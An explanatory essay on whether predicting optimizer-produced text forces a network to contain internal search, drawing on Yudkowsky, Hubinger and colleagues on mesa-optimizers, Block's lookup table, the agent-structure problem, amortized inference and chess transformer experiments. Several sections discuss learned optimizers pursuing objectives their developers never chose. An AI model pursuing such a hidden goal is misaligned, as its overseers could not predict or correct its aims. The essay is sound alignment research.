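# Does superhuman prediction require general-purpose search inside the predictor?

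## The claim and the terms it depends on

A language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting it. Given the start of a document, the network assigns a probability to every token (a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark) that could come next. The same method works for any sequence, such as chess moves or the lines of a formal proof. A predictor is a model trained to make such predictions.

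Some of the sequences that a predictor learns from were produced by optimizers, meaning people or programs that searched through many possible answers for a good one. A chess engine examines many positions before it moves, and a mathematician may spend a month on failed approaches before publishing the one that worked. The record contains the move or the proof but not the search that led to it. A model that predicts such records well, perhaps better than any person could, has somehow arrived at answers that their source found by searching. The question is whether the model must have searched too. This matters partly because a model that searches internally is looking for answers that meet some criterion, which its developers may not have chosen.

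### Next-token training and the forward pass

During training the network sees the true text up to some point and gives a probability *p* to the token that actually follows. Its penalty for that token is −ln *p*. The average penalty over a text of *T* tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Suppose the next token is a knight move in a recorded chess game. A model that gave this move a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22. The loss is 2.30 if the probability was 0.1, and 6.91 if it was 0.001. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, in the direction that lowers the average loss.

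The penalty depends only on the probability. If one network reaches 0.8 by analyzing the position and another by recognizing a familiar opening, both get a penalty of 0.22. A model that narrows an engine's move down to two candidates and gives each a probability of one half gets a fairly low penalty, 0.69, without having worked out which is better.

A good enough next-token predictor can represent any distribution over texts, including texts that took foresight to write, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it. But training may not find such a predictor. Nagarajan and Bachmann (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, distinguish training, in which the network always receives the correct earlier tokens, from generation, in which it receives its own output. They argue that on some classes of task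 the training itself can fail to produce an accurate predictor.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, information moves in one direction through a fixed stack of layers during a pass, so the number of serial steps is the same whether the next token is "the" or the key move of a chess combination. *Searching for Search* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, lists this limit among the reasons to doubt that transformers search at all. However, a long answer takes many passes, and each can use the text produced by earlier ones. Evidence that a model searches over pages of written working is therefore not evidence that it searches within a single pass.

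### Yudkowsky's argument

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) gave what is probably the best-known reply to the common argument that a model trained on human writing cannot become more capable than the humans who wrote it. (GPT is OpenAI's series of language models.) He imagined a list somewhere on the internet where each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The person writing a line picks 89 and 97, multiplies them and writes 8633, 89, 97. A predictor reads from left to right, so it gets 8633 first and has to factor it. This is easy with four digits, but as the primes grow, predicting the line quickly becomes much harder than writing it.

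Yudkowsky's other example uses hash functions, which turn any text into a short string of characters. Cryptographers design them to be infeasible to reverse. A page that lists hashes, each followed by the original text, is easy to write because the writer starts with the text, but a predictor has to work out the text from the hash. He contrasts this with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator only has to produce samples that a second network cannot tell from real ones. That generator could invent a text, hash it and print the hash before the text, whereas a predictor has to put its probability on the actual text that follows a given hash.

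Ordinary documents have the same feature in a milder form. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment showed, which perhaps no human could have predicted. A writer may also spend hours on a passage, while the model has to predict each token in a fixed number of serial steps.

This shows that human ability is not the upper limit of the training task. A predictor that matched the best human would still have some loss, and gradient descent would still push to reduce it. But that does not prove that any network will exceed human ability, and Yudkowsky says that GPT will not predict the list correctly once the primes are significantly large.

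Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, accepted the conclusion but objected to the reasoning, particularly the claim that GPT's task is "harder than being an actual human". He called the comparison a type error. Brains also predict their sensory input, and that task has no upper limit either, so a meaningful comparison has to specify a level of performance as well as a task. We also can't infer much about a system from the difficulty of its task. Someone offered a million dollars to prove a famous conjecture in the next five minutes has a very hard task and a large incentive, but doesn't become any smarter.

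Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made a related point using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption. But a policy that wins a third of its games has done nothing remarkable, and it would be odd to call it a master of a very hard game. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only to refute the supposed ceiling by arguing that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. He agreed that a claim about the two tasks in the abstract, each performed perfectly, would be false. On that reading, the three men hardly disagree about the ceiling, and the objections amount to a warning against inferring what a network does from what a perfect score would require.

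A reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay wrote that by 2024 a model trained only to predict human text had become a theoretical case, since developers also train models on synthetic data and human feedback. That case is still cleaner for studying what happens inside a predictor, because if a network trained only on prediction does search, the search must have come from learning to predict.

### From the right answer to an optimizer

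Yudkowsky's argument concerns what a predictor has to get right. The further claim concerns what the predictor has inside it, and runs roughly as follows:

1. Some training sequences are the output of optimizers such as planners, proof-writers and chess engines.
2. To predict those sequences with low loss, the predictor must output what an optimizer would output.
3. It must therefore compute the function that the optimizer computes, from problem to answer.
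4. Computing that function takes an optimization procedure.
5. So the predictor contains an optimizer.
6. The sequences cover many kinds of problem, so the optimizer is a general-purpose one.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues make a similar but more cautious inference about modeling humans. They write that humans often act as optimizers, so reasoning about humans will likely involve reasoning about optimization, and that a system that can do this can likely reuse the same machinery to optimize. They add that predicting human behavior might require running something similar to human judgment, including its internal motives.

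The trouble is that step 4 moves from the function in step 3, which only pairs inputs with outputs, to a procedure for getting from one to the other. Many procedures can compute the same function. In tic-tac-toe, one program can play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game, another by applying a few simple rules, and a third by looking up the position in a stored table. All three can make identical moves, but only the first searches. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its input-output behavior. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but only the person who designed the cap is an optimizer.

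So step 4 needs a further premise, that a network of realistic size and depth has no other way to get the answer for the given task. This may well be true for some tasks. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network that learned to play chess well, without any search built in by its designers, would plausibly have to perform something like a tree search internally, and a footnote adds the condition of reasonable computational constraints. Experiments can test that claim, but it does not follow just from the network predicting good moves.

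Steps 2 and 3 also don't quite hold. A perfect predictor of a deterministic engine would have to compute the engine's function, but real predictors are far from perfect loss. The model that gives two moves even odds, for a loss of 0.69, has computed something coarser than that function, which may take much less computation. Christiano's game is the extreme case, where the policy can't compute the function and predicts the base rate instead.

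Kulveit and Yudkowsky differ on how closely a predictor should be expected to resemble what it predicts. Kulveit remarked that the simplest way to predict a person's systematic errors is often to emulate the process that produced them, which favors the inference. Yudkowsky's essay gives reasons to doubt it. He would find it surprising if GPTs came to think as humans do, given how different their task is, and he notes that someone who predicts how a flint handaxe will chip is not mostly a process that behaves like a handaxe. Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, argues that a training objective does not describe the algorithm it produces. He cites a study by researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the network represents quantities such as the position in the line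 along helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. The words "next-token prediction" would not lead one to expect this mechanism. Alexander uses the example against people who dismiss language models as mere predictors, but it applies equally to anyone who infers from the training task that the model contains an optimizer.

### Rival definitions of search

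Whether the predictor "contains an optimizer" also depends on what "optimizer" means. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. When gradient descent produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call the network a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta" because the network is one level below the optimizer that trained it. The term describes the whole network by the kind of algorithm it runs, not a smaller agent inside it. They acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition.

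In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) thought that Hubinger and colleagues' definition captured only half of what people mean by optimization. He distinguished selection from control. A selection process, such as simulated annealing, constructs a candidate, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries again, and only the final choice matters. A control process follows a single path through the world and has to steer as it goes. A thermostat is a simple controller. A heat-seeking missile is a more sophisticated one, which may use a model of its target's motion but still work from explicit formulas, without comparing alternatives. A chess program does both, since it controls a real game by selecting among imagined ones. The missile is not an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, and Demski doubted that excluding such controllers was obviously right.

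Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) defines search as evaluating a number of candidates before returning the best one. A process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. By this measure, human problem-solving is not very search-like, because people may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities on a hard problem and rely on abstraction and analogy for the rest.

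In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) defines general-purpose search by its inputs and outputs. It takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Its key property is that one can retarget it by giving it a different goal. In Wentworth's example, a person planning a trip to the grocery store notices that time is the tight constraint, finds a gap in the calendar, and then picks whichever store is nearby, rather than generating whole itineraries and discarding the bad ones. This process counts as search under Wentworth's definition but barely qualifies under Vendrov's.

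Gauss-Jordan elimination, a textbook algorithm for solving systems of linear equations, shows how the definitions differ. Given x + y = 5 and x − y = 1, it subtracts the first equation from the second to get −2y = −4, so y = 2 and x = 3. It never tries out a value. Vendrov thought it quite strange to call this search, and it also fails Hubinger and colleagues' test, since it doesn't look through a space of possibilities. Wentworth's definition seems to include it, because the algorithm takes in a problem and returns a solution. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Oliver Sourbut raised the same worry about a related method, matrix inversion for fitting a line to data. Another critic complained that the definition included even lookup tables. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. That excludes a small table, but it may not exclude Gauss-Jordan elimination,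 which solves infinitely many systems, all of one kind, and the phrase "fairly broad" does not settle whether that is broad enough.

A\* (pronounced "A-star") finds the shortest route between two points on a map. It keeps a list of partial routes and repeatedly extends the one with the smallest total of distance covered so far plus estimated distance remaining, often the straight-line distance. All four writers' definitions count this as search, but for different reasons, and small changes to the algorithm make them disagree. If a programmer permanently fixes the destination, A\* still weighs as many candidates as before, so Vendrov would still call it search, but it loses the retargetability that Wentworth's definition relies on. If the destination can still change but the estimate of the remaining distance becomes perfect, the algorithm goes almost straight to the goal and considers hardly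 any bad routes. Wentworth would still call this search, while Vendrov would say it has become more like control.

From here on, search means a computation that considers several candidates, evaluates them against a criterion and returns one that scores well. This is close to Vendrov's usage and to Demski's selection. The candidates need not be complete answers. *Searching for Search* points out that a chess player may search over threats that any good plan has to meet, and never list whole plans. General-purpose search is search that, as in Wentworth's definition, accepts goals or problems from a broad range and returns a plan or solution for each. Direct optimization means solving a problem when it arrives, using computation spent on that problem. Gauss-Jordan elimination is direct optimization but not search. Under this usage, a network could in principle satisfy Wentworth's definition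 with some very powerful formula and still not search.

A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that searches for outputs that score well on an objective represented inside it. A chess predictor might search for White's best move only to estimate what White will play. It then outputs a set of probabilities, which it did not choose for being good for White, so searching does not by itself make the model a mesa-optimizer with White's goals.

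### How strong a conclusion

"The predictor searches" can mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that somewhere in its computation, on some inputs, the network compares two or more candidates and selects the best. Weighing two rhyme words before starting a line of verse would qualify. A stronger claim is that the network has a search procedure specific to one domain, such as a procedure that works on chess positions generally but on nothing else. The strongest is that the network has general-purpose search, meaning that the same machinery can take a chess position, a travel itinerary or a theorem and return a move, a schedule or a proof.

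Even with step 4 repaired, the numbered inference supports at most domain-specific search. A predictor could use unrelated procedures for chess, mazes and logic puzzles and still give the optimizer's answer every time. Step 6 needs the additional premise that training would merge these procedures into one. The usual argument for that premise is that a single shared procedure has a shorter description than many separate ones. Finding search inside a network trained only on chess could not establish step 6, because the network was never trained on other kinds of problems.

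## Lookup tables and what behavior alone can prove

A program can play tic-tac-toe from a stored table of at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions, since each of the nine squares is empty or holds one of two marks. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a program that holds conversations in the same way, to argue against the view that anything that behaves intelligently is intelligent. His example also shows why it is logically possible for a predictor to give an optimizer's answers without containing an optimizer.

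### Block's machine

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. If the test lasts an hour, the number of possible conversations is finite, because English has a finite number of words and people can type only so many of them in that time. Block imagined a large and clever team of programmers who list every conversation in which the machine's replies are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with it and types the second sentence. After the judge answers, the machine picks a conversation that begins with all three sentences so far and types the fourth. In a variant, the programmers store a tree with one sensible reply to each thing the judge could say at each point.

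The machine has to find the right entry, but it never compares possible replies to see which is better. Block wrote that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

Block was arguing against a careful version of behaviorism, which holds that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that the judge never makes. A monkey at a typewriter might produce an hour of good conversation by a fluke, but it would have failed if the judge had said something else. Block's machine would still have responded sensibly. It does everything an intelligent speaker does or would do, and only the process inside is different. Block concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism.

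The same argument works for search, since a complete table of a chess engine's moves would match the engine without searching. So even a system's outputs for every input do not logically entail that it searches. The table only has to be conceivable to show this, so the argument leaves open how likely a real system with those outputs is to be a table. Block accepted that people normally judge intelligence from what a system can do. He also didn't think intelligence required one particular process, and held that Martians who thought by quite different mechanisms from ours could still be intelligent.

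*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence. Even if that is right, it doesn't help anyone infer search from behavior, because search is by definition a kind of process.

### The size of the table

Block anticipated the objection that his machine would be too large to build. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and Block arbitrarily supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's test takes 100 such sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, since he was refuting a claim about the concept of intelligence.

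A trained network, though, has limited memory. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a trillion (10¹²) parameters. There are 10¹⁰ possible sequences of two tokens, 10¹⁵ of three and 10⁵⁰ of ten. A table with a row for every three-token sequence would already have a thousand rows for each parameter in the model.

Most of those sequences are gibberish, so a fairer count includes only plausible English. Stuart Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) uses an estimate that English carries about one bit of information per character, or five bits per word. At that rate, there are roughly 2 to the power 5*n* typical passages of *n* words, which is about 10¹² passages of eight words and 10³⁰ of twenty. With one row per parameter, the model would have room only for passages of up to about eight words, whereas current models predict from contexts of many thousands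 of words.

Shieber, a computer scientist, calculated how long a Turing test has to be before physics rules out Block's machine, using the most generous assumptions he could about storage. Quantum theory suggests that no region smaller than about 10⁻³⁵ meters across can hold a bit, and the accessible universe has a volume below 10⁷⁹ cubic meters. Together these allow at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounded up to 10²⁰⁰. The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so the longest conversation it can cover grows only with the logarithm of the storage. The base-2 logarithm of 10²⁰⁰ is a little under 670, and that many bits can encode about 140 words of English, or less than a minute of speech. If the storage estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit would be only about 800 words.

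A table that filled the universe would also take billions of years to consult. In a later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber accounted for the time signals need to cross the machine, which cut the limit to about 27 seconds. For a machine with a radius of one mile that stored a trillion bits per cubic centimeter, the limit would be 5.6 seconds.

These figures apply to a table that covers all possible conversations, but a judge sees only a few, and a table of just those few would be small. The judge therefore has to infer that the machine would also have handled the other conversations before concluding anything about storage. For this step Shieber borrowed the idea of an interactive proof, in which a verifier asks random questions and accepts a small, known probability of error. Suppose a judge draws *k* questions at random and the machine answers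 at least three quarters of them sensibly. The probability that a machine able to handle less than half of all questions would do this well is below e^(−k/16). That bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. The questions must be random and unknown in advance, so the bound doesn't apply to questions that the programmers picked or to a benchmark that has leaked into a model's training text.

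Shieber conceded Block's logical point but showed that a fairly short behavioral test, plus an extremely weak assumption about physics, rules out the lookup table.

### Compression without search

The same reasoning applies to a network on a narrower task. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose two ten-digit numbers to multiply. If a network with a trillion parameters gets 750 of 1,000 random cases right, it can almost certainly do at least half of all of them, or about 4 × 10¹⁹. It can't store a separate row for each, so it must have compressed the table by using some regularity to replace an enormous list with a small description.

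The school method of long multiplication is a compact substitute for a vast table of products. It fits on a page, works for numbers of any length, and never weighs one candidate answer against another. A program that factors numbers by trying every possible divisor until one works is also very short, but it does search. A chess program that contains the rules and searches through sequences of moves also replaces a vast table. The size argument shows that a capable network has found something shorter than the table, but it doesn't show whether that is a search procedure, a formula, or a set of rules of thumb.

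It can't exclude partial tables either. A table of what tends to follow each pair of tokens has 10¹⁰ rows. It would fit in the trillion-parameter model and predict ordinary text much better than guessing. A chess predictor could store the common openings and compute only the rest. Block suggested that a machine might do as well as most people with a modest number of stored conversations and some tricks like the ones in Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist by responding to keywords. Some recent writers describe language models as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits, where the entries are small computations instead of answers. Extra memory can also replace more computing time in some tasks than in others.

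### Where the table came from

The programmers in Block's story did a lot of thinking before the test began. Yudkowsky's *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), which is about consciousness, turns this into a different kind of reply by asking how the giant lookup table (GLUT) came to exist. Yudkowsky argued that something must have picked out a table that reproduces everything a certain person would say, because nearly all of the astronomical number of possible tables contain nonsense. If someone filled it in by running a detailed simulation of the person's brain, then the simulation was conscious, and the table only relays its output, much as a cellphone relays a voice. If someone made all possible tables and selected the one that talked like a person, then the selection was probably a conscious process. If a philosopher insists that the right table turned up by chance, then the philosopher has picked it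 out. Yudkowsky granted that a table that really did arise by chance would not be conscious.

Chess endgame tablebases are real lookup tables that record the outcomes of positions with up to seven pieces on the board. Programmers made them by having computers work backward from checkmate. A program that looks up one of these outcomes doesn't have to search for it, because another computer did so years earlier.

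Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), generalized the idea in 2019 by asking whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. The question has many precedents outside agent foundations, according to *Agent structure problem*, a page by Dovetail, a research group in that field. Garrabrant described agent-like architecture as something like a world model, a goal, and a search for an output that the model predicts will achieve the goal. He conjectured that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be such an architecture in the program, its causal history, or the process that brought the program to our attention. He included the last because a very simple program could print every possible lookup table, one of which would behave like an agent, but something would still have to pick out that one.

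Garrabrant said the question was not well specified, and he mostly doubted that any definitions would make the conjecture true, useful and faithful to its spirit. He wanted to count evolution as agent-like, so the search behind a wasp's fixed reaction to a stimulus would have happened as its ancestors evolved. But if every process that carries information about outcomes counts as search, the conjecture is trivial because it is true by definition.

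The conjecture holds for any trained predictor, whatever the network does internally, because there is an optimizer in the predictor's causal history. Gradient descent is an optimization process. People also wrote the training text, often after a lot of deliberation, and chess engines may have produced some of the games. The conjecture therefore implies nothing about the program itself, and would also hold for a network that had only stored an engine's moves.

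A network's training history is more informative about particular answers. If a network gives the engine's move in a position that appears nowhere in its training data, it did not get that answer from the engine, even though the engine searched many other positions. Yudkowsky's list of products and their prime factors is a clearer case, because its writers never factored anything. A network that completed such lines correctly for new products would have to factor the numbers itself. Gradient descent would have produced the factoring procedure by lowering the average loss on the training lines, without ever working on the new numbers. It would remain unknown whether that procedure tried divisors or used a cleverer method.

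In *On the Claim That a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test*, Drew McDermott (2013) drew a different conclusion from the table's origin. He supposed that cognitive science had produced a working computational model of a mind. A programmer could then apply automatic transformations that replace computation with stored results until the model became a table, without anyone having to think up the replies. McDermott argued that we should credit this table with whatever mental states we credit to the original model, since the table is only an optimized version of the model. This may be right about mental states, but it doesn't carry over to search. Search means comparing candidates, and precomputing all of a chess engine's moves removes that comparison from the program that runs during the game.

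### The agent-structure problem

Later work mostly sets the causal history aside and studies when a program's behavior implies something about its internal structure. In 2022 Thomas Kwa offered a prize for a theorem about this, and Wentworth explained his own understanding of it in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). The hoped-for theorem would show that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very probably has an internal world model and a search process. The probability would approach 1 as, for example, the system's optimization power grows. The search process would be a largely separate subsystem that interacts with the rest of the system only through a narrow interface.

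Readers offered two counterexamples. A virus can make people cough all over the world without having any model of the world. A computer with no ability to plan can wait 24 hours and then use a stored security exploit to take over thousands of machines. The exploit is in effect a lookup table with one very powerful row. Others answered that neither case is robust. The exploit works only until someone patches the flaw, whereas a system that could plan would look for another flaw. Someone else argued that almost no arrangement of a computer's memory contains a working exploit, so the explanation has to include the programmer who put it there.

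*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) reports work by Alex Altair and a team that included Alfred Harwood. They call any program that receives observations and returns actions a policy. Their working definition of an agent is a policy with a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values. They considered running every policy in every environment of some class for a certain number of steps, then discarding those that perform below a threshold. Some lookup tables would survive, since for any successful policy there is a table that copies it. So the team also limited the length of a policy's description. A table needs a row for every possible sequence of observations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time. Over a long enough run, a limit that leaves room for a compact policy excludes the table that copies it.

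*Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a short piece written during a fellowship under Altair, makes this last step exact. It defines a lookup table as a program that stores a representation of each input and each output and finds the matching entry. The entries can be encoded, as long as the program can tell them apart. A standard result of information theory sets a minimum length for such a table. With *N* inputs and *N* outputs, all different, the table has 2*N* entries, and each needs log₂(2*N*) bits on average. For 71 pairs the minimum is about 1,015 bits, so a 1,000-bit program that gets 71 such pairs right is not a lookup table. If outputs repeat, the common ones can have shorter codes, and the minimum is the number of entries times their entropy (a measure of how varied they are). A program that computes a function by a general method stays the same length however many inputs it is tested on.

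This proves a modest claim. Applying the bound directly to a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters would require about 200 billion different correct answers. Shieber's random sampling avoids this requirement but introduces a tiny probability of error. The bound also reveals little about how the program works once a pure lookup table is ruled out. The program may compute another function that happens to agree on the tested inputs, or it may combine a lookup table with other computation. For example, a program could keep the last digit of a whole number and look up the square of that digit in a table of ten rows. It would be correct for infinitely many inputs, and in the comments the author counted it as really computing the function, because the first step captures something general about the function. A commenter also pointed out that a program could search by trying every possible output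 and checking each one, and this would pass the length test as easily as a direct formula does.

Altair's team hopes to prove a theorem that gives the minimum agent structure a model must have, given its size, running time and performance. That minimum would rise toward full agency as the run gets longer and performance approaches the ideal, with descriptions kept as short as an ideal agent allows. Altair wrote that this is not yet a conjecture, because most of the terms, including the degree of agent structure, are undefined.

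The choice of environments matters. If they are all mazes without loops, a policy that keeps to the left wall will always find the way out. It is short and works in mazes of any size, so it passes both filters without a map or a plan. Altair proposes requiring more varied environments, where such simple rules should fail. Nobody has proved that all such rules would fail, and he accepts that some policies might reach perfect performance in the limit with no agent structure. Dovetail considers that a potentially welcome result, because a system could then perform reliably across many environments without being the more dangerous kind that plans.

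## Amortized inference, or learning the answers a search would give

A function fitted to many solved problems can often answer new ones, which a lookup table can't do, and it may not need to search to do so. Statisticians call this amortized inference. In accounting, a business amortizes a large cost by spreading it over many years. Amortized inference similarly spreads the large amount of computation used in training over many later problems, each of which takes only one run of the trained function.

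### The two objectives

The term comes from variational inference, a method for estimating hidden causes. Suppose a hidden quantity *z* produced an observation *x*. In a model of handwriting, *x* might be the image of a digit and *z* a few numbers that describe its slant and shape. The goal is the posterior p(z | x), the probability of each value of *z* given *x*. Computing it exactly usually means adding up over every possible *z*, which takes far too long. Variational inference instead picks a family of simple distributions q(z; λ), such as bell curves with mean and variance λ, and looks for the member closest to the posterior:

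λ\*(x) = argmin_λ KL( q(z; λ) ‖ p(z | x) )

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and is zero only when they are the same. Nobody knows the posterior in advance, so programs minimize an equivalent quantity they can compute. This is direct optimization, because the minimization starts again for every new *x*.

The amortized version trains a network f_φ, with parameters φ, to go from any *x* straight to a good λ. It minimizes the average divergence over many observations:

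φ\* = argmin_φ E_x [ KL( q(z; f_φ(x)) ‖ p(z | x) ) ]

The first objective has a separate unknown λ for each observation, while the second has a single set of parameters φ shared across all observations. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) applies the same idea to any setting where similar optimization problems recur, including robot control, and reports that amortization can be many orders of magnitude faster than solving each problem from scratch.

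The network can be trained on problems that come without solutions. One method is to run a slow solver on each problem and train the network to copy the results. Another is to score the network's own answers by the original criterion and adjust φ to improve the score, as *Meta Optimal Transport* (2022) does. A next-token predictor learns in the first way, by copying recorded answers.

A small example shows how little may be left of the optimization once training ends. Let *z* come from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and let *x* be *z* plus random noise, also with variance 1. An estimate *m* of the hidden value should be close to 0, where *z* usually lies, and also close to the observation. The loss that balances the two is

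J(m; x) = ½m² + ½(x − m)²

Its slope is 2m − x. The direct method starts at m = 0 and repeatedly subtracts a quarter of the slope from m. For x = 3, the first four estimates are 0.75, 1.125, 1.3125 and 1.406, approaching the posterior mean of 1.5. The method has to start again for each new observation.

The amortized method can learn a function of the form f(x) = wx. Its average loss over many observations is ½E[x²] · (w² + (1 − w)²), which is smallest at w = ½, so the learned function halves the observation. Given 3, it returns 1.5 without generating any other estimate or computing the loss, which was needed only during training to set *w*. A statistician could derive the same formula by setting the slope of the loss to zero, so you can't tell from the finished function whether it was learned or derived.

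### Millidge's distinction

Beren Millidge, while at Conjecture, brought this vocabulary into the debate about what kind of optimizer an AI system is. His standard example of a direct optimizer was a program that builds a tree of possible moves and chooses the best. He counted almost all contemporary machine learning as amortized. He thought people use both methods, since they do familiar things automatically but can plan when a task is new and they concentrate.

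One of his readers gave an example that keeps the criterion fixed. Suppose developers have a reward model, a network that scores a chatbot's answers. They can have the chatbot generate many answers to each question and return the one with the highest score, which is direct optimization. Or they can use the scores to train the chatbot until its first answer tends to score well. The second approach takes more computation in advance and much less per question.

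Millidge argued that, with unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best solution to its problem, while an amortized optimizer would find the best statistical estimate of that solution given its data. His example was asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves a problem nobody has solved yet. The training text contains only people's speculation about the solution, so a better model of that text would produce better imitations of the speculation. Similarly, a network that learned to predict a fast chess engine perfectly would reproduce the engine's mistakes, some of which the engine would correct if it had more time.

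Another reader objected that extra computing power can also produce more data, as when a program learns a game by playing itself. The claimed difference in limits also depends on how the amortized system is trained. If training scores its answers by the original criterion, a flexible enough function minimizes the average loss by giving the best answer to every problem in the training distribution, as the direct optimizer would. Both methods reach 1.5 in the example above. The difference in limits comes from training a system to copy answers instead of scoring its answers by that criterion, so it does apply to a pure predictor, which only copies.

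The distinction classifies systems by how they came to produce answers, and this may not settle what they do when they produce one. Millidge raised the problem himself in a postscript. For some problems, the best way for the learned function to get the right answer might be to solve the problem directly, in which case amortized training would have produced a direct optimizer inside the network. He thought this would be difficult for current networks, because tree search seems to need repetition and branching, which a forward pass doesn't readily support. (His conclusions about safety rest partly on this.)

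A critic found this overconfident, arguing that the idea that direct optimization needs repetition comes mostly from textbook search algorithms. According to the critic, nobody really knows what architecture direct optimization requires, and the large space of feed-forward networks may well contain direct optimizers. The critic added that any system can be described as modeling a distribution, so the description can't show that a system is harmless. Someone else suggested that imitating goal-directed people as well as language models do probably takes something close to search. Another reader replied that training on that scale could also produce heuristics that merely look goal-directed. None of them had measurements, but some exist for chess.

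### Chess without a search tree

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a chess engine's search a network could learn to replace. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million games between people on the website Lichess. For every legal move in each position, the engine Stockfish 16 searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one processor about 24 years to compute. The team then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimate, sorted into 128 bins, from a position and a move.

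The labels alone required searching 530 million positions, so the network would have to choose roughly that many moves before amortization reduced the total amount of search.

To play, a program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) counts such players as searching one move deep, which is reasonable because the program compares candidates and returns the best. Ruoss and colleagues say the method uses no explicit search. The network itself only evaluates each move, and the experiment removed the tree of replies and counter-replies that an engine would examine.

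The largest network reached a rating of 2895 against people in blitz (fast) games on Lichess. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points higher can expect to score about 75%. Against other programs there, the network's rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference: people resign lost games that programs would keep playing, the two groups of players rarely meet, and programs are better at exploiting the network's occasional tactical mistakes. In a tournament among programs, its rating was again 2299, against 2711 for Stockfish with the settings used to produce the training data. At that gap, Stockfish would score about 91% against the network. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, while Stockfish solved 99.8%.

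Stored answers can't explain this, since only 1.33% of the puzzles started from a position in the training data. But the "grandmaster" label that Ruoss and colleagues gave the network is doubtful. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) prefer "master", because almost all the evidence from games against humans comes from online blitz, and nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls of classical chess. Ratings also depend on the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) rates the same DeepMind networks by their results against Stockfish and gets 2505 for the largest and 2584 for one half its size.

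The network had two recurring failures during games. Its input was the current position without the earlier moves, so it couldn't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. The team added a rule to catch this. The network also sometimes failed to finish won games. A forced win in three moves and one in five both count as a 100% chance of winning, so its scores didn't favor the quicker one, and it could keep switching plans without ever winning. When its top five moves all scored above 99%, the surrounding program used Stockfish, a chess engine that does search, to choose among them.

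Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, offers a cleaner test. Its networks' policy output gives a probability for every move in a single pass, so no outside program has to compare moves one at a time. *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) compared networks on difficult Lichess puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800. The policy of Leela's BT4 network solved more of them in one pass per move than DeepMind's largest network did by evaluating every legal move. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports a later tournament in which the BT4 policy was rated 2374 and DeepMind's network 2299, although the BT4 policy used less than a fiftieth of the computation per move. When BT4 instead evaluated the position after each legal move, its rating rose to 2466.

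BT4 learned by predicting which moves a search had spent its time on, so it is a direct case of amortizing a search. Much of its advantage comes from an architecture that treats each square of the board as a token and adapts to the way pieces move. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) put BT4's policy 270 points above the policy of the project's best older design, which used more computation. Networks that use the same amount of computation can therefore differ in chess skill depending on how they are built, so the performance of one network is poor evidence for a general limit on single-pass play.

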